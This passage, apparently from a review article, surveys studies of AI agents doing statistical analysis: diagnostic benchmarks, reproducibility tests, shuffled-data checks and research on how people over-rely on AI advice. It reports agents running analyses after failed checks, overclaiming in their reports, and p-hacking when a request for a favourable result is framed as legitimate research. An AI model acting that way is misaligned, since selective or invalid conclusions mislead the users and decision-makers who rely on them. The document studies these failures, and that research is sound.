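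In one project, inspectors on an electronics line accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the line must keep its share of rejects at or below 2%. Before anyone can rely on the reject counts, the inspectors must agree well enough with an answer key. Kappa measures this agreement, with an allowance for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An inspector who matches the key on 80% of boards, when guessing would match it on 50%, has a kappa of 0.60, the lowest value that passes. In the two versions described here, the inspectors fail a first test, the company rewrites its criteria, and the inspectors take a second test. In one version, the lowest kappa among the three inspectors on the second test is 0.94, so the agent should go on to the production records. In the other, it is 0.55, so the agent should end the project and recommend replacing judgement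 by eye with an instrument.

GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in 2026, made all four decisions correctly on the version with the successful second test. It found that the line was rejecting 3.11% of boards and that one of the two machine heads that place components had a clearly higher reject rate than the other. The run took about three minutes and cost 58 cents.

On the other version, GPT-6 Astra calculated the kappa of 0.55 correctly and wrote that the new criteria had not established a reliable measurement system. It then analysed the production records anyway, charting the reject share over time, comparing the overall figure of 1.25% with the 2% limit, and testing the two heads against each other. All 13 models in the study calculated both kappas correctly on this task and then charted the unreliable counts.

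Those counts could easily mislead. If the inspectors passed half of the bad boards and rejected no good ones, the true share of bad boards would be 2.5%, which is over the limit.

Across all the matched decisions, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued (95% interval 86% to 97%) and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or diverted (8% to 30%). No model did well when it should have stopped or diverted, with scores ranging from 10% for Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-flash to 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score in the benchmark, got 23%.

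Together, the 13 models faced 676 decisions to stop or divert and got 548 wrong. The table sorts these errors by what the agent had reported about the check.

| What the agent reported | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The correct value, which ruled out the next analysis | 201 |
| An incorrect value | 111 |
| A value that would have allowed the next analysis | 101 |
| Nothing, because it had not run the check | 82 |
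| Nothing, although it had run the check | 51 |
| A value that the scoring program could not verify | 2 |

In the 201 errors in the top row, the agents reported a correct diagnostic but ignored it. These errors outnumber the 82 omitted checks by more than two to one. The agents reported a correct diagnostic for 272 of the 676 decisions. Doing so helped only a little, since they got 74% of those decisions wrong, compared with 86% of the others.

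In 174 of the 201 cases, the agent's own record lists the failed check before the analysis that the check ruled out. This doesn't prove that the model had read the result, because one script can run both. An agent could avoid the mistake by reading the check's output before writing code for the analysis, as a careful analyst does.

The agents also sometimes went back when they should have moved forward. At two points in the benchmark, a successful trial of an improvement meant that no further investigation was needed, but the agents investigated anyway in 23 of 39 cases. When the trial had failed and they did need to go back, they made only one mistake in 26 cases. A tendency to run every analysis the data allow would explain both this pattern and the failure to stop.

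The instructions may have encouraged that tendency, because Peng and colleagues did not tell agents that they could finish a task by stopping early. In the inspection project, the researchers also asked whether the reject share had held steady and how it compared with the limit, so an agent that calculated both was partly following instructions. They acknowledge this conflict, but it cannot fully explain the errors, because most models still got fewer than half of these decisions right when the researchers added permission to stop.

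The benchmark is also stricter than ordinary practice. Among the 155 real projects that Peng and colleagues collected, only 16 of 63 gauge studies applied one of the criteria that the benchmark enforces. The benchmark also treats each threshold as final, but an analyst can sometimes justify continuing after narrowly missing one, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos did. No engineers have attempted the tasks, so nobody knows how often people would stop after missing a threshold.

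### What reaches the reader

Peng and colleagues' main score counts any computation that a failed check rules out, even if the agent warns the reader not to use it. In the inspection project, GPT-6 Astra began its report by telling managers not to certify the reject performance, and it described a later figure as "not a capability certification". The agent had wasted some effort, but its report would probably not have misled a manager.

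To find out how often reports mislead, the researchers had three certified Six Sigma experts judge whether each report in a sample drew a conclusion or recommended an action that the data did not support. The experts did not know which model had written each report. The sample covered 40 decisions to stop or divert and 20 matching decisions to go on, from 11 of the 13 models. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all the stop-or-divert decisions those models reached, and estimated that 47% of the reports behind them were misleading, with an interval from 31% to 61%.

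The two measures differ because agents that ran a forbidden analysis handled the result responsibly about half the time. In 17 of the 32 sampled cases that the scoring program had marked wrong, the agent acted on the invalid evidence in its report. In the other 15, it withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. In this sample, the program counted 17% of the agents' stop-or-divert decisions as right, and the experts counted 50%.

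By the experts' standard, the agents also did worse on decisions to go on, scoring 75% rather than 90%. Six of those 20 reports claimed more than the data supported, even though the check had passed. Some of the 47% may therefore reflect a general tendency to overclaim rather than a failure to heed diagnostics. The experts' standard narrows the difference between the two sets of decisions from 73 percentage points to 25.

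An agent can also give a warning in one part of a report and disregard it in another. One agent calculated a capability index, which divides the distance from the average to the nearest specification limit by three standard deviations. The process had shifted during the period, and the agent warned against treating the data as one process. Its summary still gave the index of 0.60 as the long-term performance.

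Suppose a part must measure between 9 and 11 mm, and a machine's parts average 9.6 mm one month and 10.4 mm the next, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm in each month. The capability index is 1.0 in each month. Pooling the two months raises the standard deviation to about 0.45 mm and lowers the index to about 0.75, which is wrong for both months. Agents often made this kind of calculation. In 18 of the tasks, the agent should have switched to another analysis because of an unstable process or a similar failure. In 216 of 234 first attempts at these tasks, agents calculated capability after the stability check had failed, and in only 6 did they follow the correct route to the end.

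Of the 18 cases in which a report acted on invalid evidence, 10 were in reports by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote only 12 of the 40 reports in the sample. None of the six reports by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on invalid evidence. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that models with similar computation scores may differ in how well they warn the reader.

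AI graders could not replace the experts. Peng and colleagues gave three language models the same 40 reports and questionnaire, and the models classified 30%, 52% and 72% of the reports as relying on invalid evidence. The experts' unweighted figure was 45%.

### Why the genetics tasks went better

The same researchers built 16 genetics tasks with the same design and gave them to three OpenAI models. Over three attempts, GPT-6 Astra was right on 22 of 24 decisions to stop, GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 and GPT-5.6 Luna on 17. On the industrial tasks, the same models had scored between 22% and 25%.

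In half of the genetics tasks, the agent compares gene activity in treated and untreated cells. If a laboratory processed all the treated cells in one batch and all the untreated cells in another, no calculation can separate the treatment's effect from differences between the batches. The instructions included this rule and its consequence, that such a design supports no comparison. In the industrial tasks, the models had to supply both the rules and the consequences of violating them.

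Peng and colleagues then removed the consequences from the instructions, leaving only the numerical thresholds. On first attempts, the three models' correct stops fell from 20 of 24 to 17. The drop came from one check in the other half of the tasks, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. If the patients and the healthy volunteers have different ancestry, any variant that is more common in one ancestral group can falsely appear linked to the disease. The models stopped in four of six cases when the instructions said that people of separate ancestry cannot be compared, and in none when that sentence was removed.

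Seventeen out of 24 is still far better than the industrial results, so the stated consequences explain only part of the difference. The genetics instructions always gave the thresholds. In the gene-activity tasks, the software also withheld some later data until the agent had declared the result of a check, which may have prompted it to think about that result. The subject and the position of the checks also differed. The experiment cannot separate these influences.

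Even here, in nine of the ten wrong decisions under the full instructions, the agent had already reported a diagnostic result that should have made it stop. The better results therefore came from making the same kind of mistake less often.

### Recomputing published results

Agents look more capable when the job is to find the right columns, choose a reasonable model and run it. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text and data of 180 published studies and asked it to test one claim from each. They told it to write its own code and not to copy statistics from the paper. It analysed each study five times.

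Eleven studies produced no usable estimate. In 80% of the remaining 169, most runs reached the paper's conclusion. To compare effect sizes, the researchers converted them to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The model's average estimate was within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 reached the paper's conclusion about as often, and came within 0.05 of the published effect in 34% and 31% of the studies, respectively.

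The model can fail to match a published result without making a mistake. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the researchers supplied data from a later replication, where effects are often weaker. People reanalysing the same papers don't match the published results very closely either. Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the studies, and the table compares their results with the model's for the 82 where the model produced a usable estimate.

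| Agreement with the published study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

This does not make the model a better analyst than the people. The human analysts could choose any approach they could defend, while the model's instructions probably kept it closer to the paper. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. Holtdirk and colleagues also note that the models' training data may have included these papers. They found no sign of direct copying, but training on a paper could still make it easier for a model to choose the expected analysis.

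Agreement on the conclusion is also an easy test to pass. Each claim stated what the paper had found, so an agent that answered "supported" every time would have agreed with almost every paper. The effect sizes are better evidence of competence, because they show that an agent can often recover a published estimate from raw files for a few dollars at most. When the researchers gave the model only the abstract, it came within 0.05 in 22% of the studies, compared with 24% when it had the full paper. It seems to have based its analysis mainly on the claim and the available columns, with little help from the description of the methods.

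The researchers also found a serious reporting error in nine runs. The agent ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements by rank, on five observations and reported the test statistic, 15, as a z-score. A z-score of 15 would be overwhelming evidence, but here 15 is the sum of the ranks (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) when all five differences point the same way, and its two-sided p-value is 0.0625. The researchers noticed because the error produced a Cohen's d of about 40,000, and they had decided in advance to inspect any value above 10. They excluded 20 of 6,300 runs for this and similar errors. Their filter would not have caught a mislabelled statistic that led to a believable effect size. They also did not score whether the agents had checked the assumptions of their models.

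### Newer models

These studies tested models of different ages, and companies have since released newer ones.

| Study | Main models tested | Examples released since |
|---|---|---|
| *Fisher-R1* (P-Bench) | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Zhang and Branson | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4; later Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 |
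| Peng and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

P-Bench's scores are the most likely to be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists analysing scientific data and generating plots among the model's abilities, and a model of its generation would probably do better than GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks. Peng and colleagues ran the DMAIC-Bench tests more recently, in September 2026. Zhang and Branson found that newer models made fewer mistakes in converting the neuroscience data, but no combination of model and prompt they tried eliminated the failures.

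## Repeated runs and data with no pattern

Most of the benchmark scores come from between one and five attempts at each task, and a user normally makes only one. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can lead to a different analysis when it is asked again. An assistant with a success rate of only 5% would still get its first answer right one time in twenty, so one correct answer is weak evidence of reliability. At the same 5% threshold, ten correct answers in ten runs put the success rate above about 74%, and a hundred in a hundred put it above 97%.

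A user who can't judge whether an answer is right can still check whether repeated answers agree. But the answers will also agree if the assistant makes the same mistake every time. To detect such a mistake, researchers need data for which they already know the answer, which they can make by shuffling a real file until it contains no pattern.

### The same question a hundred times

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o 41 questions from statistics and data science courses at the University of Edinburgh, 100 times each. Each reply could earn up to three points: one for finishing, one for matching the reference answer, and up to one for code that ran on another machine. They measured instability by the standard deviation of each question's 100 scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

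Instability generally rose with difficulty, reaching 0.99 for medium questions on charts and 1.00 for hard questions on regression and classification. Ni and colleagues conclude that a single run on these questions was about as likely to fail as to be fully correct.

That may be too strong for the category as a whole. Scores between 0 and 3 vary most when half are 0 and half are 3, but the paper doesn't say whether an instability of 1.00 means that maximum or only the most unstable group in the study. For one of the hard regression questions, the answers had the correct numbers in 92% of runs.

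The same question called for a model predicting professors' evaluation scores from ratings of their beauty, along with the fitted equation. GPT-4o interpreted the coefficient correctly in 99 of 100 runs but did not discuss its p-value in 51. The exercise required only the equation, so this was not clearly an omitted check. Still, whether a student learned that the p-value mattered depended on which reply they got.

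Other gaps were more consistent across replies. One exercise asked for a principal component analysis, which condenses many columns into a few, and asked whether to put the columns on a common scale first. Of the replies, 99% dealt with scaling, but only 16% justified the number of components, which the question had not mentioned. A user who repeated the question three or four times would probably get the same omission each time and so have no reason to notice it.

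Ni and colleagues ran GPT-4o and three smaller OpenAI models, all now old, between March and June 2025. They do not claim that newer models are equally unstable.

### Real and shuffled answers compared

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with shuffled data. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, 11 data sets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data, wrote an explanation and gave a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

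The researchers removed the pattern from a file by shuffling each column separately. In the shop's spreadsheet, this would put March's sales beside August's advertising and November's rainfall. Every column would keep its average and spread, but any relationship between columns would be due to chance.

The agent analysed each real file 100 times and each shuffled file 100 times. The runs also differed in ways that should not affect a competent analyst. Some files had added irrelevant columns, some had column names like "feature1", and some had the column names swapped while the descriptions stayed correct. Some questions began with a statement that the answer was surely yes or no.

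The researchers then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 100 scores at random from the 100 obtained, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times, and the data set passed if fewer than 5% of the averages were 50 or lower.

The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data:

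overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smooth curves showing how often the agent gave each score x. The overlap is the area that lies under both curves. It can be estimated roughly with two categories. If 60% of the scores on real data are above 50 and 40% below, while on shuffled data 10% are above and 90% below, the overlap is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. An overlap of 1 means that the agent gives each score as often on shuffled data as on real data. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

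| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
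| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
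| Does having children reduce affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five data sets passed both checks, five failed both, and the school data passed only the Yes check. Rewolinski and colleagues say that a positive conclusion lacks good support in six of the 11. This is less serious than it sounds, because the agent's average answer was no in the five data sets that failed both checks. Most users who asked once about those data sets would not have concluded that there was a pattern.

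All 11 data sets produced at least one yes, including the five where the average answer was no. Yes answers were rare for the monkey contests, where an average of 29.9 and a standard deviation of about 5 mean that at most five of the 100 scores can have been above 50. But even a rare yes is a danger, because a user can easily rerun an agent and may do so until it gives the answer they hoped for. If 10% of runs give a stray yes, ten runs will produce at least one about 65% of the time. A user who instead makes five runs and accepts the majority answer will be misled less than 1% of the time.

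Five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of the data sets reliably, and the footballer data needed about 15. The school data were misclassified more than half the time with fewer than about 50 runs, and the mortgage data needed nearly all 100. The check can also give misleading results when there are very few runs. If three runs all score above 50, every average drawn from them is also above 50, and the p-value comes out near 0.0001 however weak the evidence is.

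### Limits of the two checks

The researchers tested their method on artificial outcomes in which they controlled the strength of the pattern. When there was no pattern, every data set failed both checks. As the pattern grew stronger, the agent's scores mostly rose, but they dropped on the questions about affairs and page layouts, which asked about an effect in the opposite direction to the pattern.

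Like any significance test, the Yes check does not measure the size of the difference. The mortgage data passed with an average of 53.5. With 1,000 runs and the same spread of scores, an average of 51 would also pass, though few people would call that a yes.

A conclusion can pass both checks and still be false. In the earlier regression of air passengers on rice production, the apparent relationship came from two rising trends, which shuffling would destroy along with every other pattern. An agent that trusted the regression would find a relationship in the real data and none in the shuffled data, so it would pass both checks with a meaningless result. The same problem arises with any confounding variable. The checks show whether the agent is responding to something in the data, but not whether it is what the user asked about.

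The checks also cannot distinguish a justified no from a missed effect. The agent's average score on the monkey data was 29.9, even though the source paper's title reports that the location of a contest outweighs superior numbers. Shuffling every column separately also breaks links among predictors, such as that between age and years of marriage. This could make the file look odd and lead an agent to answer more cautiously than it would on realistic noise. Rewolinski and colleagues propose future work using shuffles that preserve those links.

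In a further test, they replaced the comparison data, which had no pattern, with data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The footballer and mortgage data then failed to pass both checks, because the agent tended to say yes to the 1% data as well. A pattern that small can be statistically significant in a large file. The stricter comparison is the useful one for a school deciding whether to hire more teachers, because the school would need to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost.

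### How an agent finds a pattern in noise

The researchers could explain the vast majority of the agent's yes answers on shuffled data by one of two mistakes. In some cases, the agent misread its own test. For the question about affairs, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, with a p-value of 0.78. A regression that adjusted for age, religion and other factors gave a p-value of 0.87. Yet the agent wrote that the data provided evidence for the hypothesis and gave a score of 80, apparently treating a high p-value as strong support. McShane and colleagues had also found models' interpretations erratic and incorrect.

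This is a clear case of an ignored diagnostic. The agent ran the right tests and printed the right numbers, but drew the opposite conclusion, although its instructions said that a relationship without statistical support should get a no. The mistake wasn't visible from the score alone, but a user who read the whole explanation and knew what a p-value was could have caught it.

In other cases, the agent ran several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. On the shuffled data about children's copying, it tested the effects of age and of eight cultural sites on two outcomes. Age had no significant effect on either outcome, and site had none on the first. Several sites differed significantly on the second, with a smallest p-value of about 0.006, and the agent gave a score of 70 for what it called strong evidence of cultural variation. One age effect and seven site comparisons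 for each outcome make 16 tests. If the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.006 or lower about 9% of the time in pure noise. The shop's ten predictors had the same false-driver problem, but here the agent did the searching without the user asking for it.

The researchers also looked for the stage at which runs began to differ. They used another agent system to analyze ten of the data sets repeatedly under each kind of change, then had a language model compare the results step by step. The runs were most consistent in which predictor they studied, less consistent in their control variables and statistical model, and least consistent in their conclusions, so two runs can fit much the same regression but interpret it differently.

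### The agent's own estimate of its reliability

An easier remedy would be to ask the agent how sure it is. Rewolinski and colleagues gave each finished analysis to a second session of the same agent, which could read the code and the conclusion but not run anything. The second session estimated how many of 100 slightly different but reasonable repeats would give a more positive score. The researchers already had the other runs, so they could compare each estimate with the true figure.

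The reviewing agent's estimates were poor. Their rank correlation with the true figures was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have helped most. The agent hedged on both, with most estimates between 30 and 70. Accurate estimates would have covered the whole scale, because the most positive run in a set has no runs above it and the least positive has nearly all of them above it.

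The question, an unusual one, was whether another run would give the same result. Users most need to know this, but the answers were a poor substitute for running the analysis again. An assistant that says it is 90% confident is making a different kind of claim, and the experiment does not measure how often such claims hold.

### Pressing for a result

So far the question stayed the same or changed in ways that should not matter. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also changed what the user seemed to want. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025 (two versions of Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen). The data came from the footballers' red cards, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate but let it choose how to clean the data, which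 control variables to include and which statistical model to use.

Even so, the results varied widely. In the voter data, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, and they still did after a second AI had reviewed every analysis and removed the invalid ones.

The five prompts ranged from one describing the hypothesis as probably false to one with instructions to find the strongest possible support for it. Between these two prompts, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points in the voter data and by 66 in the programming data. Most of the increase came from the two prompts with instructions to search exhaustively through models and subgroups, prefer one-sided tests, and avoid using held-back data or correcting for multiple testing. The stronger of the two added that the user did not care how the agent got there. Simply describing the hypothesis as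 plausible or implausible made a modest difference. That result is more relevant to someone who mentions in passing what they hope to find.

The AI reviewer rejected a third of the analyses, for faults such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing measures of uncertainty. It rejected 23% under the neutral prompt and 57% under the most demanding one. Removing these analyses narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not close it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the reviewer and one of the four analysts, and its own analyses had the lowest rejection rate, so the ranking of analysts by rejection rate deserves some suspicion.

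Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) studied the same danger in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the researchers gave the two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way to report the bounds of uncertainty, they searched systematically through specifications, and the estimates grew most where the study's design left the most room for choice.

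The agents tested by Bertran and colleagues often did search when told to, which seems to conflict with this finding. But their prompts also gave a respectable reason, presenting the task as a stress test of how strongly the data could be made to support a hypothesis. In both studies, an agent was willing to search for a favourable result if the request sounded like legitimate research. Such a request is hard to refuse because reporting how an estimate varies across specifications is legitimate research. It becomes harmful when the report gives only the favourable end of the range.

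An agent can also reach a different conclusion from nearly the same estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 independent runs each. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in 10% of runs with a neutral prompt and in 90% when instructed to look for supporting findings, although the estimates hardly changed.

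An analyst can guard against this by setting a rule beforehand, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule rather than adopt a weaker one. A typical neutral run produced about 53 estimates. Roughly ten were negative and significant and forty were compatible with no effect, so a report that quoted only the ten could mislead even if it quoted them accurately.

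Pressure can also make a model too sceptical. Balani and Panda gave a model written summaries of results and collected 30 replies to each combination of summary and prompt. With neutral wording, only one of 120 replies drew a wrong conclusion. When told to be brutally critical, the model cast unjustified doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 replies. When asked for any sign of significance in a study with only 24 observations, it was wrong in all 30. The study was too small to tell whether there was an effect, but most replies called the result a credible finding of no effect, instead of making the expected false claim of significance.

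In another of their summaries, an apparent effect disappeared after adjusting for text length. None of the 120 replies reached a wrong conclusion, whichever prompt was used. That summary stated explicitly that the result had failed its robustness check, which probably made the failure hard to miss. The researchers used one summary of each kind and an AI judge, so their percentages describe these four cases, not data analysis in general.

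### Human teams with the same data

Human researchers also disagree. In the original study of the footballers, 29 teams received identical data. Twenty found significant evidence that dark-skinned players got more red cards, and nine did not. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score those 29 reports on the agent's scale. 76% of the human reports counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

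Two different answers from an agent are therefore not necessarily a sign of error, because the question may allow more than one reasonable analysis. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents the written method of one of the 29 teams and letting them make the choices it left open. The agents' estimates then clustered around that team's estimate.

The larger comparisons disagree about whether agents vary less than people. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams on six questions about 720 million trades in a European futures market. The agent's results usually varied much less. For the yearly change in clients' share of trading, the middle half of estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points for the agent and 1.2 for the human teams. On more complex questions, the agent's typical answer also tended to differ from the human one.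 Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams, and that Claude Code tried about three times as many models per run as Codex.

The studies' set-ups probably explain part of this. The agents in the immigration study could explore the files and search the web. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 received only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran. A fair number of human teams treated outliers or removed the opening and closing periods of the trading day, but GPT-5.2 rarely did either. It had little chance of noticing outliers because it could not look at the data.

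Some of the AI's results were easy to reject. A tenth of the runs reported that the fraction of client trades using market orders grew by 120% a year or more, but a fraction cannot keep more than doubling every year. Human estimates included even more extreme values on most of the other questions. Huang and colleagues define an AI "error" as a departure from what human teams do, and they stress that the human choice is not always better.

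Human analysts' opinions may also affect their results, though the evidence is mixed. The immigration question came from a project in which 73 teams analysed the same data. Bertran and colleagues cite it as showing little connection between researchers' beliefs and their findings, while Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that did find one. They also found that giving their agents an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, which changed only when the agents were told directly to find support.

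Repeated runs of one model are a weaker safeguard than separate teams, because all the runs share the model's tendencies. If GPT-5.2 almost never handles outliers, a hundred runs can agree closely on an estimate that outliers have distorted. New data provide a more independent test. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) lets agents search separately for better ways to combine forecasts, then evaluates the results on data held back from the search.

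## Studies of how people judge and use the advice

An omitted check does no harm if the user notices that it is missing and runs it. To do that, the user has to doubt an answer that reads well and know what it leaves out. Most experiments on this kind of doubt use questions unrelated to statistics. In a smaller group of studies, researchers observed people reviewing data analyses.

### Longer explanations

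In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people three older models' answers to exam and trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers with their explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. Most lacked the expertise to judge the exam answers themselves, just as the shop owner lacks the expertise to judge a regression.

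The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often people had given the right one the higher probability. Guessing would succeed in 50% of pairs, and people succeeded in about 59% or 60%. The probabilities that the models computed internally, which users never see, succeeded in 75% to 78%. (These are not the same as an agent's stated confidence, which proved a poor guide in the repeated runs.)

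In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind of reply, the bare answer, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with long explanations, succeeding in 54% of pairs, compared with 57% for bare answers. Likewise, two extra paragraphs on how regression works would probably make the shop owner trust the reply more, even if those paragraphs added no checks.

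People also trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and they judged answers more accurately when that wording matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Likewise, an owner warned that nobody has validated the sales model would know to be careful, but not how far off the forecast might be.

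### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen questions that the model would get wrong, and its answers were almost always incorrect.

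The third of the five experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Group | Declined | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
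| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With these payments, a typical participant would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 38 cents with it. A participant who declined every question would lose nothing. Across all the unpaid groups whose answers the researchers marked, people were correct 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people using the AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

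The unaided group's confidence includes ratings from people who had declined to answer, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all of those people had rated their confidence at zero, the others would have averaged only about 36. Paying people made them consult the AI a little less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, and the share of declined questions in the unpaid groups fell from 35% to 1%.

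These questions were about films, which limits what the experiments can show about statistical advice. The reply to the shop owner was true but incomplete, unlike a wrong answer about the colour of a uniform, which is false. The owner could also test the advice against the sales file. Current assistants are usually right about routine statistics, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that is usually right. Still, the experiments suggest that having an answer available makes people less likely to ask whether they know enough to give one.

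Other experiments included good advice as well as bad. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar problem when people answered questions about videos. A helpful assistant made people much more accurate. When the assistant was deceptive, people who had not watched the relevant part gave few correct answers but were as confident as people with no assistant.

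### Reviewing an analysis

Unlike film viewers, professional analysts can open the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people at a large software company review analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early assistant that ran code. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. The reviewers could see the code, a plain-language explanation and the data at every stage, and they had already learned from a practice task that the assistant made mistakes.

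In 41 of their 52 reviews, the analysts began by examining what the assistant had done, and they often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. Many of the errors they found were visible in the results. One analyst saw that a search for Nivea products had missed the brand Nivea Men, and another saw that an answer about Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. In at least five of the 39 reviews of a faulty analysis, the analyst noticed no problem.

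Careful checking sometimes falsely reassured analysts. One analyst doubted a table of results, compared the assistant's explanation and code with the data, and wrongly decided that the table looked "more or less correct". Another used the explanation and code to work out what the result should look like and took the match as confirmation, but an expectation based on the assistant's reasoning will contain the same mistake.

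These errors were all in data handling, such as filtering on the wrong value, and Gu and colleagues did not test omitted diagnostics. Their results still suggest why an omission is hard to catch, since a residual plot that nobody drew leaves no trace in the output, unlike a wrong brand or film. A reviewer who checks only what the assistant did could approve every step of the reply to the shop owner.

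In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied a situation closer to the owner's. They asked 28 marketing and sales professionals, none of whom worked in programming or data science, to find flaws in eight analyses of a television company's sales over 27 weeks. The participants read explanations of the analyses but did not see the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. In the first survey, which had ten participants, the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

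Even so, all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad decision. They flagged explicit mistakes more often than missing elements. When asked to review a list of new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one that the AI should have added. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks left out the season. People in marketing know that sales rise at Christmas, but they apparently did not think to apply that knowledge to a technical text.

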